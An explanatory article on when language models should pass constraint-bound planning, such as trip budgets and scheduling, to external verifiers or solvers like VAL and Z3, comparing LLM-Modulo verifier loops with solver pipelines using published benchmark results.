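# When language models should hand constraint-bound planning to external verifiers and solvers

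## Hard constraints, verifiers and solvers

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions to reach a goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces it to about 1966 and the effort to let a wheeled robot act on its own. For decades, people who used it had to describe their problem in a formal language for a specialized program. It is much easier to ask a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for a plan in ordinary English. But the plan may overspend the budget or book two things for the same hour, and it will read as smoothly as one that works.

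A language model can handle such a request in roughly three ways. It can write the plan alone (direct planning). It can write the plan and pass it to an external verifier, a separate program that checks a finished plan against stated limits but does not search for plans. Or it can translate the request into a formal problem (formalizing) and pass that to a solver, a program that searches for a plan meeting those limits. Using a verifier or a solver is delegation, because a program outside the model does the checking or searching. The arguments for and against delegation rest on ideas much older than language models.

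### What makes a constraint hard

A hard constraint is a requirement that a plan either meets or breaks. If the limit is 400 dollars, a plan that costs 401 dollars fails, just as one that costs 4,000 does. A preference, which some writers call a soft constraint, only ranks plans. If a traveller would rather have the quieter hotel, a plan with the noisy hotel is worse but still valid.

Whether a limit is hard depends on the person who sets it, and the wording doesn't always make this clear. "Around 400 dollars" might mean that 410 is fine, or it might mean that 400 is all the person has. Somebody has to decide which meaning applies before a program can check a plan against the limit.

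Planning research began with hard constraints. Classical planning, as Aiello and Georgievski define it, assumes that a plan either satisfies the goal or doesn't, and designers added preferences to the standard planning language only later. Some goals can't be stated formally at all. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), who were working on planning for space operations, mention in *VAL* goals that are political, ambiguous, secretive or likely to change. Their solution was to have people make the plan and a program check the parts that a formal language could express.

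### A trip with one workable plan

Suppose a traveller has 400 dollars for a flight, two hotel nights and a museum visit. The visit costs 30 dollars and starts at 14:00 on the day of arrival. Flight A costs 180 dollars and lands at 10:00. Flight B costs 120 and lands at 16:00. Hotel X charges 110 a night and hotel Y charges 80. That leaves four combinations:

| Flight and hotel | Total cost, museum included | Landing time | Result |
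|---|---|---|---|
| A and X | 180 + 220 + 30 = 430 | 10:00 | Over budget |
| A and Y | 180 + 160 + 30 = 370 | 10:00 | Works |
| B and X | 120 + 220 + 30 = 370 | 16:00 | Misses the museum |
| B and Y | 120 + 160 + 30 = 310 | 16:00 | Misses the museum |

Only A with Y works. B with X costs the same and B with Y costs the least, so a test that checked only the price would also accept both of those.

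This small example involves three jobs. One is testing a plan. If somebody proposes A with Y, checking it takes a short sum and a comparison of two clock times. Another is finding a plan, which takes more work because the search may have to go through all four rows.

Proving that no plan exists is yet another task. If the budget is cut to 350 dollars, A with Y no longer works, but that doesn't show whether the other three combinations fail. To prove the trip impossible, one can check every combination in the table or reason from the constraints. Only flight A lands in time, the flight and the museum together cost 210 dollars, and the remaining 140 won't cover two nights even at the cheaper hotel. This argument rules out every combination without listing them. Good solvers get much of their speed from this kind of reasoning.

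A verifier only checks the plans it is given. No plan fits the 350-dollar budget, so the verifier will correctly reject every one, and after ten rejections the traveller still can't tell whether to keep trying or find more money. A solver searches for a valid plan, and many solvers can also prove that none exists.

### Two ways to state a planning problem

The trip is a constraint satisfaction problem. Such a problem has variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints on which values can go together. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking any constraint. In the trip, the variables are the flight and the hotel, and each has two possible values.

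A lot of office and travel planning takes this form. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to calendars, multi-city trips and series of meetings. In calendar scheduling, the values are start and end hours between 9 and 17, and the constraints are the required length of the meeting and the hours when someone is busy. For trips, the paper pairs days with cities, and the constraints include which cities are connected and in which direction.

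Other problems involve a sequence of steps whose number nobody knows in advance, where each step changes what is possible next. These are the business of classical planning. A classical planning problem consists of

- a set of facts that can be true or false, where a *state* is the collection of facts true at one moment,
- a starting state,
- a goal, meaning facts that must be true at the end, and
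- a set of actions, each with preconditions (what must hold before the action) and effects (which facts it makes true and which it makes false).

If the preconditions of an action *a* are met in state *s*, carrying it out removes the facts in del(*a*) and then adds those in add(*a*), producing the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions are met when its turn comes and the last state contains the goal.

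Aiello and Georgievski illustrate this with a person in a locked home who wants to be outside with the keys. Three facts matter (inside or not, keys in hand or not, door locked or not), so there are 2³ = 8 states. The plan is to get the keys, unlock the door and leave. The standard language for writing such problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from the first International Planning Competition in 1998. In PDDL the unlocking action could look like this, if any key opens any door:

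```
(:action unlock
  :parameters (?d - door ?k - key)
  :precondition (and (locked ?d) (has ?k))
  :effect (not (locked ?d)))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders for particular doors and keys. The precondition is that the door is locked and the person has a key in hand, and the effect is that the door is no longer locked. If the first two steps of the plan are swapped, it still contains all the right actions, but it fails immediately because the person tries to unlock the door without a key.

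Classical planning drastically simplifies the world by assuming that the planner has complete information about the starting state, that every action has exactly one outcome, that only the plan's actions change anything, and that actions take no time. Later versions of PDDL relax some of these assumptions by adding numbers, durations and preferences.

A classical planning problem can also be converted into a constraint satisfaction problem by fixing a maximum plan length *k*. The variables then represent what is true at each step and which action comes next. A program can try *k* = 1, *k* = 2 and so on until it finds a plan.

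### Why testing is usually cheap and finding may not be

A program can test a plan for the trip by going through the constraints once, and a classical plan by running through its actions in order. The work grows with the length of the plan but hardly at all with the number of possible plans. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013) says that validating a plan often takes much less computation than generating a valid one, so its method uses a validator to score candidate plans. In the tests reported in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018), the widely used validator VAL checked plans from 27 families of competition problems, and its slowest reported run took about 0.6 seconds.

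Checking a plan can be harder when quantities change continuously. Howey and colleagues give the example of an action during which *t*⁴ − 3*t* + 1 must stay above 0 for every time *t* between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at the start and 73 at the end but is negative at *t* = 0.5, so checking only the endpoints would miss the violation. The validator has to find where the curve crosses zero. Budgets and opening times rarely need this kind of check.

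Finding a plan is harder, because the number of candidates multiplies with every decision. With *n* variables and *d* possible values each, there are *d*ⁿ combinations. Ten decisions with five options each give about 9.8 million combinations, which a program testing a million a second would get through in ten seconds. Twenty such decisions give 95 trillion, which would take the same program three years, although the problem description is only twice as long. Amonkar and colleagues contrast *n* + *d*, for writing the problem down, with *d*ⁿ, for solving it in the worst case.

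Constraint satisfaction with finite domains is NP-complete. Checking a proposed solution to a problem in the class NP takes polynomial time, which means that doubling the size of the problem multiplies the work by at most a fixed factor. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and the general methods for solving them can take exponential time.

Classical planning is at least as hard. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) recall in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* that this holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. They also note that a plan of polynomial length takes polynomial time to check, but for some problems even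 the shortest plan is exponentially long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, each move is trivial to check, but 20 disks require 1,048,575 moves.

These results describe the hardest problems of each size as size grows without limit, so they don't show that a particular problem is hard. A trip with four combinations is easy to plan even if it belongs to an NP-complete family of problems. Aiello and Georgievski warn that we may learn very little from worst-case complexity about the problems that typically come up in a given field. In *The CP-SAT Primer*, Krupke notes that solvers handle many theoretically hard optimization problems reasonably well in practice. According to *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011), Bylander himself attributed the gap between theory and practice to methods that exploit the structure of a particular kind of problem.

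The results also hold for any solving method, because they are about the problems themselves. A solver will run for years on a hard enough instance, so NP-completeness alone is no reason to prefer a solver to a language model. Ordinary requests are small, but only experiments can show whether a model will get them right.

### The main kinds of program

A verifier for the trip could be a few lines of ordinary code that add up the bill and compare the landing time with 14:00. For plans in PDDL, the usual tool is VAL, which Howey and colleagues first built for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. VAL reads the domain, problem and plan. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes how it checks each action's preconditions in turn, then compares the final state with the goal. If either check fails, VAL returns an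 error. It can also suggest repairs to a flawed plan, a feature Howey and colleagues added for human planners.

A classical planner is a solver for PDDL problems. The simplest design, forward search, starts from the initial state, tries the possible actions, and continues from each resulting state. Without guidance, this is impractical for large problems. Aiello and Georgievski describe a freight problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, in which the "load" action alone has 45 million versions. Practical planners therefore use heuristics, which estimate which states are closer to the goal, and derive them automatically from the problem's description. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that such planners typically solve tasks within seconds on a single processor core.

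SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers take logical formulas instead of actions. They extend SAT solvers, which look for values of true-or-false variables that make a formula true. SAT solvers can handle millions of variables, according to *ConstraintLLM* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). SMT solvers add specialized components for arithmetic and other domains, so a budget can be written as an ordinary inequality. Researchers most often pair language models with Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft Research.

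Constraint-programming solvers work directly on variables, domains and constraints. They include ready-made constraints such as AllDifferent, which requires that no two variables share a value. They also propagate constraints, so once the 14:00 museum visit is fixed, the solver can rule out flight B. Employee scheduling is the standard example in Google's *Constraint Optimization* guide. Integer-programming solvers, such as the commercial product Gurobi, need the problem written as linear equations and inequalities over whole numbers. Shi and colleagues argue that scheduling rules can become very cumbersome in that form. Both kinds of solver can search for the best plan as well as for any valid one, so they can still take preferences into account. The hard constraints determine which plans are allowed, and the solver then picks the cheapest of those, or the one with the nicest hotel.

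### Soundness and completeness

A verifier or solver is *sound* if it never accepts or returns a plan that breaks the constraints it was given. A solver is *complete* if, given enough time, it finds a plan whenever one exists and can otherwise prove that none does. Either property is easy to achieve without the other. For example, a solver that never returns anything is sound but useless. Corrêa and colleagues point out that planning directly with a language model guarantees neither property, so they checked every plan from their models with VAL.

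Soundness guarantees only that a plan satisfies the constraints the program received. If someone enters the trip budget as 450 dollars instead of 400, a sound verifier will accept flight A with hotel X at 430 dollars.

Soundness is also a property of a method, and software can fail to implement its method correctly. Validators are supposed to be trustworthy because they are much simpler than planners, but *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) finds VAL's C++ code difficult to inspect. Abdulaziz and Lammich found several bugs in it. In one, VAL treated the facts (P OA OB) and (P O AOB) as the same because their object names run together into the same letters, so it could accept an incorrect plan. It also rejected some valid plans and crashed on 111 competition problems. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported the bugs and wrote a replacement with a machine-checked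 proof of correctness, which ran about as fast as VAL on most of the problems. None of the wrong verdicts had appeared on the competition problems, so VAL is probably still far more reliable than the planners it is likely to check. Even so, a paper's claim that its tools are sound deserves slightly less than full trust.

Completeness also has a practical limit, because it guarantees an answer only given enough time. Real solvers stop at a time limit, and some problems are too hard for them. Z3 therefore has three possible answers, as *Z3 API in Python* explains: "sat" if it found a solution, "unsat" if no solution exists, and "unknown" if it couldn't determine either. Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* likewise reserve a separate code for a problem that the solver has proven infeasible. If an application reports "unknown" as "no such trip exists", it makes a claim that the solver hasn't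 proven.

Even when a planner reports that no plan exists, that answer is harder to trust than a plan. Anyone can run a returned plan through a verifier, but in classical planning a claim that no plan exists has no comparably short evidence in general unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which most researchers believe they are not, as Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020) explain in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*. They built a planner with a machine-checked core, used it to test Madagascar, a leading planner of the time, and found that Madagascar sometimes reported that a problem had no plan of a certain length when it did have one.

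## The view that an external verifier should test every plan

Checking a plan usually takes far less work than finding one, so a language model can propose candidate plans while ordinary software rejects the bad ones. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, turned this idea into a general design called LLM-Modulo, a name borrowed from SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers. The group, which works on automated planning at Arizona State University, thought some researchers relied on models too much, by trusting them to plan alone, and others too little, by using them only to translate requests for solvers, which wastes most of a model's knowledge.

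Their argument splits planning into two jobs. One is knowing the domain, including which actions exist, what each requires, and how people usually go about the task. The other is assembling that knowledge into steps that don't interfere with each other. Models have plenty of knowledge, and the paper likens them to a "doddering know-it-all". But people easily mistake knowledge for a working plan, because they never carry out most of the plans they read. For example, a wedding plan can list the hall, the caterer and the band in a sensible order, and nobody notices until the wedding day that the caterer and the band both need the only loading door at noon.

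Kambhampati and colleagues argued that models can't assemble working plans, citing their 2023 tests, in which only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. The rate fell further when they disguised the names of the actions and objects. Renaming doesn't change the problem or affect a classical planner, so they concluded that models mostly recall plans that look similar. They also argued that models can't check their own plans, and the section "Whether a model can check its own plan" covers the experiments on that claim. If both claims are right, something outside the model has to ensure that a plan is correct.

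Testing every plan would help even if models were better at planning. Without a verifier, the user of a model that gets 95% of its plans right can't tell which 5% are wrong.

### How the loop runs

TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel requests with a database of flights, rooms and restaurants, provides a good example. One request is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach on 1,400 dollars. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, gave it to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and ran the loop like this:

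1. The model receives the request, the relevant data and a sample plan, and writes an itinerary in a fixed format.
2. A format critic checks that a program can read the itinerary and that no field is missing. (A critic is a component that tests one aspect of a plan.)
3. The other critics test the constraints, such as the budget and the room rules. Here they found that the chosen room had a minimum stay that the trip didn't meet, and that the breakfast on day three wasn't in the data.
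4. A controller merges these complaints into a new prompt, together with the request and the failed plan, and the model tries again.
5. The loop ends when every critic accepts the plan, or after ten rounds.

In the general design, the hard critic can be the validator VAL for a plan in PDDL, or a simulator in other domains. Style critics assess softer qualities, such as whether a plan suits the user's tastes or is easy to explain. A language model can be a style critic, because only the hard critics have to accept a plan before the user gets it. The controller can also summarize the critics' feedback or steer the model towards a different kind of plan.

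Results depend on what the new prompt contains. On calendar scheduling, GPT-4o-mini did consistently worse when the feedback was only that a time didn't work than when it listed every conflict, but listing only the first conflict worked about as well as listing them all. Asking for several candidates in each round raised the model's score after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%. Gundawar and colleagues also tried deleting rooms from the prompt once a critic had ruled them out, which is a crude version of the pruning that solvers do. The deletions raised GPT-4o's score on TravelPlanner from 21.1% to 36.1% but barely helped GPT-4o-mini.

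A critic can also suggest a repair. In *SynthCorp* (2026), which simulates a company's activity to create test data, a model proposes when each event should start and how long it should last. A solver for timing constraints keeps the proposed time if it is feasible and otherwise moves it to the nearest feasible time.

Experts help build the critics, or the formal model behind them, once per domain, and for each problem the user fills in whatever the request left out. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop because reviewing every draft would take people too much time, and because a person who knows the answer may unintentionally steer the model to it. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic in a similar way, by watching its questioner.

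An obvious objection to this approach is that someone has to build the critics. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a verifier can take substantial work, and that using a simulator instead still requires someone to write the simulator. They answer that models can write most of the code. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4-Turbo to write critics for budgets, cuisines, room types and several other constraints. After small fixes to syntax and function calls, these worked as well as the benchmark's own critics.

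That is encouraging, but the researchers told the model what each critic should test and which data it could use, and they had working code to compare the results with. In a new domain, a developer has to work out which critics are missing, and a missing critic causes no compiler error. Even benchmark builders make mistakes when writing checks. The original code for the calendar task accepted only one answer per problem, so it would have rejected other valid meeting times, and Gundawar and colleagues had to change it.

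### What acceptance guarantees

If the test for each encoded constraint is sound, every plan the system releases meets all of those constraints. This is because the system releases a plan only if it passes every test, and a plan that passes a sound test meets the corresponding constraint.

The proof doesn't depend on the model, so a program that typed random characters would have the same guarantee if the same critics tested its output. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that the guarantee doesn't cover how long a correct plan takes to appear. Random typing might eventually produce one, but nobody could wait for it. Even with critics that make the output trustworthy, the system needs a model that can produce a correct plan in a reasonable time.

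This is why the loop isn't complete in the sense that many solvers are. It finds a plan only if the model writes one, and there may be valid plans that the model would never write. Its rejections also can't show that a request is impossible, as with the 350-dollar trip, and asking the model doesn't settle whether it is. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, 100 impossible block-stacking problems. It identified 27 of them as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. When they disguised the vocabulary, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

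Kambhampati and colleagues ask why anyone would use such a loop when planners already exist. They accept that a solver can need orders of magnitude less computation on problems it can handle, but they argue that verifiers cover more kinds of problem. A solver needs the whole problem in one formal language, whereas each critic can test one constraint in its own way, and adding a critic doesn't mean rebuilding the others. They compare this to planning NASA missions, where no reviewer can certify the whole plan and each can only say that they have no objection within their own area. People who favour solvers think this approach sacrifices too much, as the next section explains.

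### Gains measured in 2024

The 2024 results come from models that are several generations old, but they still show what a verifier adds to a planner that often fails.

The group's earliest experiments used VAL as the critic. Within 15 rounds, accuracy reached 82% on Blocksworld, where blocks must be stacked into given towers, and 70% on Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages. Accuracy reached only about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with misleading names. VAL was just as reliable there, but the model seldom wrote a valid plan.

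On TravelPlanner in May 2024, ten rounds of the loop raised GPT-4-Turbo's success rate on 180 requests from 4.4% to 20.6%, and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 0% to 5%. In November, Gundawar and colleagues tested newer models and added three scheduling tasks from a benchmark called Natural Plan. The table gives the percentage of correct plans for each model alone and with up to ten rounds of the loop.

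| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 |
| Trip planning | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 |
| Meeting planning | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

Every score rose, but most TravelPlanner requests still had no valid plan after the loop. In trip planning with ten cities, the hardest version of that task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 8 correct plans out of 200 to only 15.

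The loop's main benefit, which the pass rates don't show, is that it detects failed plans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone gave a wrong itinerary for about 96% of the TravelPlanner requests, and nothing marked those as wrong. With the loop, 25% of the requests got a correct itinerary, and the system detected that it had failed on the other 75%. For someone about to buy plane tickets, that is a much bigger improvement than the rise from 4.4% to 25% suggests.

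These experiments also gave the loop an unusual advantage, because the critics that guided the model's revisions were the benchmarks' own grading code. No such code is available when planning a trip for a real traveller.

Valmeekam and colleagues then tested o1-preview in the loop on their hardest problems. They allowed up to ten rounds but stopped earlier when the gains levelled off or, for trip planning, when the cost became too high.

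| Problem set | Alone | With verifier | Rounds | Total cost, alone and with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 or more steps | 23.7% | 98.2% | 7 | $52, $139 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to marked squares) | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 | $43, $203 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | 10 | $27, $56 |
| TravelPlanner | 10% | 65% | 10 | $68, $432 |
| Trip planning, 10 cities | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | $131, $535 |

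Without help, o1-preview was barely better than GPT-4o on TravelPlanner, but with a verifier it solved more than twice as many requests. So a verifier isn't necessarily less useful for a better model. The better model may make better use of the criticism, although Valmeekam and colleagues couldn't examine this because OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning.

A cheap model given many attempts can also beat an expensive one given a single attempt. On calendar scheduling, GPT-4o-mini reached 97% in a 50-round loop for $2.48, while o1-mini alone reached 94% for $2.70.

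### Using the verifier before the request arrives

In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) test whether a model can learn from a verifier in advance. The model works through practice problems while a program looks for the first illegal step in each plan. They then add the right answer for that step to the prompt. If the model tried to walk through a wall from square (3,4), for example, they add a line listing north and south as the only legal moves from that square. After 60 practice problems, they stop changing the prompt and give the model new problems without a verifier.

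On an 8×8 grid with two rooms, this raised DeepSeek V3's share of legal plans to 89%, and all of those plans reached the goal. The best competing method scored 59%. The model learns the rules from the corrections better than it learns to look ahead. In Sokoban, 46% of the plans were legal but only 20% reached the goal, because a legal move can push a box into a corner where it gets stuck.

One of Kumar and Cohen's comparisons bears directly on LLM-Modulo. A verifier commented on each proposed move during the test itself, but only 55% of the resulting plans on the 8×8 grid were legal. The model received correct feedback, but evidently nothing stopped it from submitting an illegal plan. LLM-Modulo's guarantee comes from withholding any plan that fails verification, and feedback only helps the model reach one that passes. Without that final check, the 11% of plans that are still illegal after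 the practice problems would reach a user without warning. A developer could put the trained prompt inside a loop, where it would reduce the number of attempts needed and the final check would still apply.

### Two systems that divide the work

*Engineering an Agentic Scheduler*, a November 2026 post by Sze and Zhang on Microsoft's developer blog, describes a system that schedules martial arts training for several teams sharing one facility. In the running example, a team needs four daytime hours of Muay Thai sparring, split into two-hour sessions at least two days apart. Before scheduling starts, the application turns such requirements into explicit constraints. The model then looks up free slots and proposes placements, and ordinary code tests session length, total hours, spacing and conflicts. A person reviews the result.

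The model also handles wishes such as keeping Friday fairly light. No program can test that until somebody decides how many hours count as light, and Sze and Zhang say this kind of interpretation is why they use a model. The division is sensible, but the code checks only the spacing of the sessions, so a plan can pass even if Friday doesn't feel light.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) is for people who have no developer to write the constraints. GPT-4 extracts rules from the user's request and translates them into temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "A must happen before B". The system translates the rules back into English, and the user confirms or corrects each one. GPT-4 also writes the plan. A model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach, then tests the plan against the rules. GPT-4 gets three attempts in all to write a plan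 that passes.

The weak point is translation, because GPT-4 converts both the rules and the plan into the checker's language, and the checker could approve a translated plan that differs from the one the user reads. Users can catch a wrong rule when they see it in English, and the participants in a 12-person study cared a lot about having that chance. When Lee and colleagues removed the confirmation step, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had their rules wrong. Participants rated the full system as more useful and satisfying than GPT-4 alone, although these ratings don't measure how many plans were correct.

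VeriPlan also lets users loosen a rule with a slider, and the paper's own example shows how this can go wrong. A counsellor must escort three family members to another room, one at a time. One is in conflict with the other two and can't be left alone with either. After a few failed attempts, the imagined user relaxes a rule so that the counsellor can take two people at once. But the problem can be solved under the strict rules, in the same way as the puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage. The counsellor can take the difficult person first, bring them back when returning for the third person, and take them again last. The user gave up a hospital safety rule because the model hadn't found this plan. A verifier's rejections don't show whether a valid plan exists, whereas a solver would have found this one at once.

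### Constraints that nobody encoded

A verifier can't catch a violation of a constraint it doesn't have. Natural Plan's meeting task asks for a schedule that meets as many friends as possible, but the critic that Gundawar and colleagues describe tests only whether each meeting can take place, so a schedule with a single meeting would pass. With real requests, a verifier lacks many more constraints, because travellers don't think to mention that they can't climb stairs or that they'd like to sleep before a morning flight.

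The usual reply is that an incomplete verifier is still better than none, and figures from the May 2024 study give a rough idea of how much better. TravelPlanner separates hard constraints, such as the budget, from "commonsense" ones, such as choosing only restaurants that are in the data. Of the 180 itineraries GPT-4-Turbo wrote on its own, about 44 met every hard constraint, but only 8 met the commonsense constraints as well. A verifier that knew only the hard constraints would have stopped about 136 of the 172 faulty itineraries. It would also have approved about 36 faulty itineraries along with the 8 good ones, so an approved itinerary would still usually be wrong.

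Retrying until a plan passes makes this worse. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of being fully correct and a probability *q* of passing the tests while breaking a constraint they don't cover. More attempts lead to more approved plans, but the fraction of those that are wrong stays at *q*/(*p* + *q*). With the figures above, *p* is 8/180 and *q* is 36/180, so 20% of users have a faulty approved plan after one attempt. After ten independent attempts, 77% do, 17% have a good plan, and 6% have no approved plan.

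Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that fails on a request once will probably fail on it again. With all the critics in place, GPT-4-Turbo solved 20.6% of the requests in ten rounds, whereas independent attempts would have solved about 36%. So 77% is probably too high, but retrying against an incomplete verifier still turns failures that the user would have seen into failures that look like successes. Developers who can't encode every constraint should therefore keep the number of attempts low or have a person review what passes. They can also list what the program tested, such as "budget and opening times checked, walking distances not checked", so that a traveller knows what still needs checking.

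## The view that a solver should do the search

Unlike a verifier, a solver can find a plan or prove that none exists. Some researchers therefore want the language model to stop writing plans and only translate the request into a formal problem and the solver's answer back into ordinary language.

The main argument for having a solver do the search is that describing a problem is much easier than solving it. As a trip gets longer, its description grows far more slowly than the number of possible plans, and a language model that translates the problem for a solver only has to handle the description.

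### Three systems from 2023

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to robot planning. A person writes a PDDL file listing the robot's possible actions and supplies one sample problem with its translation. GPT-4 then translates each new request into objects, a starting state and a goal. A classical planner, Fast Downward, has up to 200 seconds to find a plan, which GPT-4 turns into English.

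They tested seven kinds of task, with 20 problems each. GPT-4 solved at most half the problems of any kind when it planned directly with a sample plan in the prompt. With the planner, the success rate was 85% or higher on five of the seven. Most of the failures came from faulty translations. In a task where robots paint floor tiles, for example, GPT-4 left out some of the connections between tiles, so the problem the planner received had no solution. Without a sample translation in the prompt, the system solved none of the problems.

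*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to logic puzzles, using four kinds of solver, including Z3. On one set of puzzles, it beat step-by-step reasoning by 7.1% when the answer needed no chain of deductions and by 39.4% when it needed the longest chains. That fits the argument about description and search, because a longer chain of deductions doesn't make the puzzle much harder to write down.

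When a solver couldn't read the model's formulas, Pan and colleagues sent the error message back to the model for another try. On a set of puzzles written by experts, this raised the share of GPT-3.5's translations that ran, from 66.7% to 84.3%, but the accuracy of those that ran barely changed, from 61.8% to 64.3%. A well-formed formula that mistranslates the puzzle produces no error message, so the model isn't prompted to correct it.

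Such results leave it unclear how much of the gain comes from the solver and how much from writing the problem down carefully. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) separated the two on mathematical word problems that require systems of equations. An OpenAI code model scored 46.5% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 54.5% when it first wrote the problem as constraints and then solved them itself, and 69.4% when Z3 solved them. Writing the constraints therefore added 8 percentage points, and using the solver added about 15 more.

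Z3 can also report that the constraints contradict each other. A puzzle in a test set has an answer, so a contradiction means the model mistranslated the puzzle. *SatLM* then gives no answer instead of a wrong one. Some travel requests, however, are impossible. If the solver finds no plan, either the traveller has asked for too much or the model has made a mistake like the one with the floor tiles. The section "Whether the formal problem matches the request" covers how often such mistakes occur.

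### The trip as a set of constraints

The trip from the first section can be written for an SMT solver roughly like this:

```
choose flight from {A, B}
choose hotel  from {X, Y}
choose museum from {yes, no}

fare    = 180    if flight is A,    otherwise 120
landing = 10:00  if flight is A,    otherwise 16:00
rate    = 110    if hotel is X,     otherwise 80
ticket  = 30     if museum is yes,  otherwise 0
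cost    = fare + 2 * rate + ticket

rule: if museum is yes, then landing <= 14:00

require "visit":  museum is yes
require "budget": cost <= 400
```

The first block lists the decisions, and the second contains the prices and times. The rule connects the museum with the flight, and the last two lines state what the traveller asked for. None of these lines specifies how to find a trip, and their order doesn't matter.

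The solver returns "sat", with flight A, hotel Y, the museum visit and a cost of 370 dollars. It can find this plan without trying all the combinations, because the "visit" requirement leaves only flight A and the budget then leaves only hotel Y.

If the budget line changes to `cost <= 350`, the solver returns "unsat", meaning that no trip meets the constraints. It can also return an *unsatisfiable core*, a set of constraints that can't all hold together. Here the core is "visit" and "budget". Dropping "visit" allows flight B and hotel Y, which cost 280 dollars, and dropping "budget" allows flight A and hotel Y again.

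This core is minimal, because removing either requirement resolves the conflict. In optimization, a minimal set of this kind is called an irreducible infeasible subset (*Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models*, 2023). Z3 doesn't always return a minimal core, so an application may have to remove constraints one at a time to see which ones the conflict depends on.

The core shows which requirements conflict, but not by how much. To measure the gap, the application can keep the "visit" requirement, drop the budget and ask for the cheapest trip, which costs 370 dollars. It can then keep the budget, drop the visit and ask again, which gives a trip for 280 dollars. The language model can turn the two results into an offer: "No trip with the museum fits into 350 dollars. You could spend 20 dollars more, or skip the museum and pay as little as 280."

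The offer also depends on which constraints the developer named. The prices have no names because the traveller can't change them. The two-night stay has no name either, but the traveller might be happy with one night, which would bring the trip with the museum down to 290 dollars. If the developer had named the length of the stay as a requirement, it would have appeared in the core, and the application could have offered a shorter trip.

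### Z3 on TravelPlanner

The best-known test of this approach for travel is by Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*. They used TravelPlanner, the benchmark on which Kambhampati's group had tested its verifier loop. Their pipeline has four stages:

1. The model turns the request into a list of steps in English for setting up the problem.
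2. It translates each step into Python code that looks up flights, hotels and restaurants and adds constraints to Z3.
3. Z3 searches for a plan for up to 30 minutes.
4. The model turns the result into an itinerary.

The prompt contains three sample requests with handwritten steps, divided into nine topics such as dates, transport and budget. It also contains handwritten code for nearly every kind of step. For a three-day trip to one city, for example, the sample steps create two journeys and put the first on day one and the last on day three. A five-day trip to two cities needs three journeys, so the model must work out that the extra journey can fall on any day between the first and the last and write a constraint for it that the three-day sample doesn't contain.

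The table shows the percentage of requests for which each system produced a fully correct itinerary.

| System | 180 validation requests | 1,000 test requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| o1-preview alone | 10.0 | not tested |
| Mistral Large with Z3 | 66.7 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4 with Z3 | 93.3 | 90.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus with Z3 | 93.3 | 93.9 |

The models planning alone had all the travel data they needed, so missing information doesn't explain the gap. The verifier loop, with access to the benchmark's grading code, had reached 20.6% with GPT-4-Turbo and 65% with o1-preview. Both approaches required people who knew the benchmark's constraints to write code for them. The solver pipeline probably did better because Z3 could search for a valid itinerary, whereas the loop relied on the model to write one.

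The failures with Z3 were also less harmful. On the validation requests, GPT-4 with Z3 gave three travellers a wrong plan and nine no plan, while GPT-4 alone gave 172 a wrong plan.

Changing the prompt had a moderate effect on GPT-4's success rate. The rate fell from 93.3% to 86.7% when GPT-4o reworded the whole prompt for each request, and rose to 98.9% when the model first summarized the request in a fixed format.

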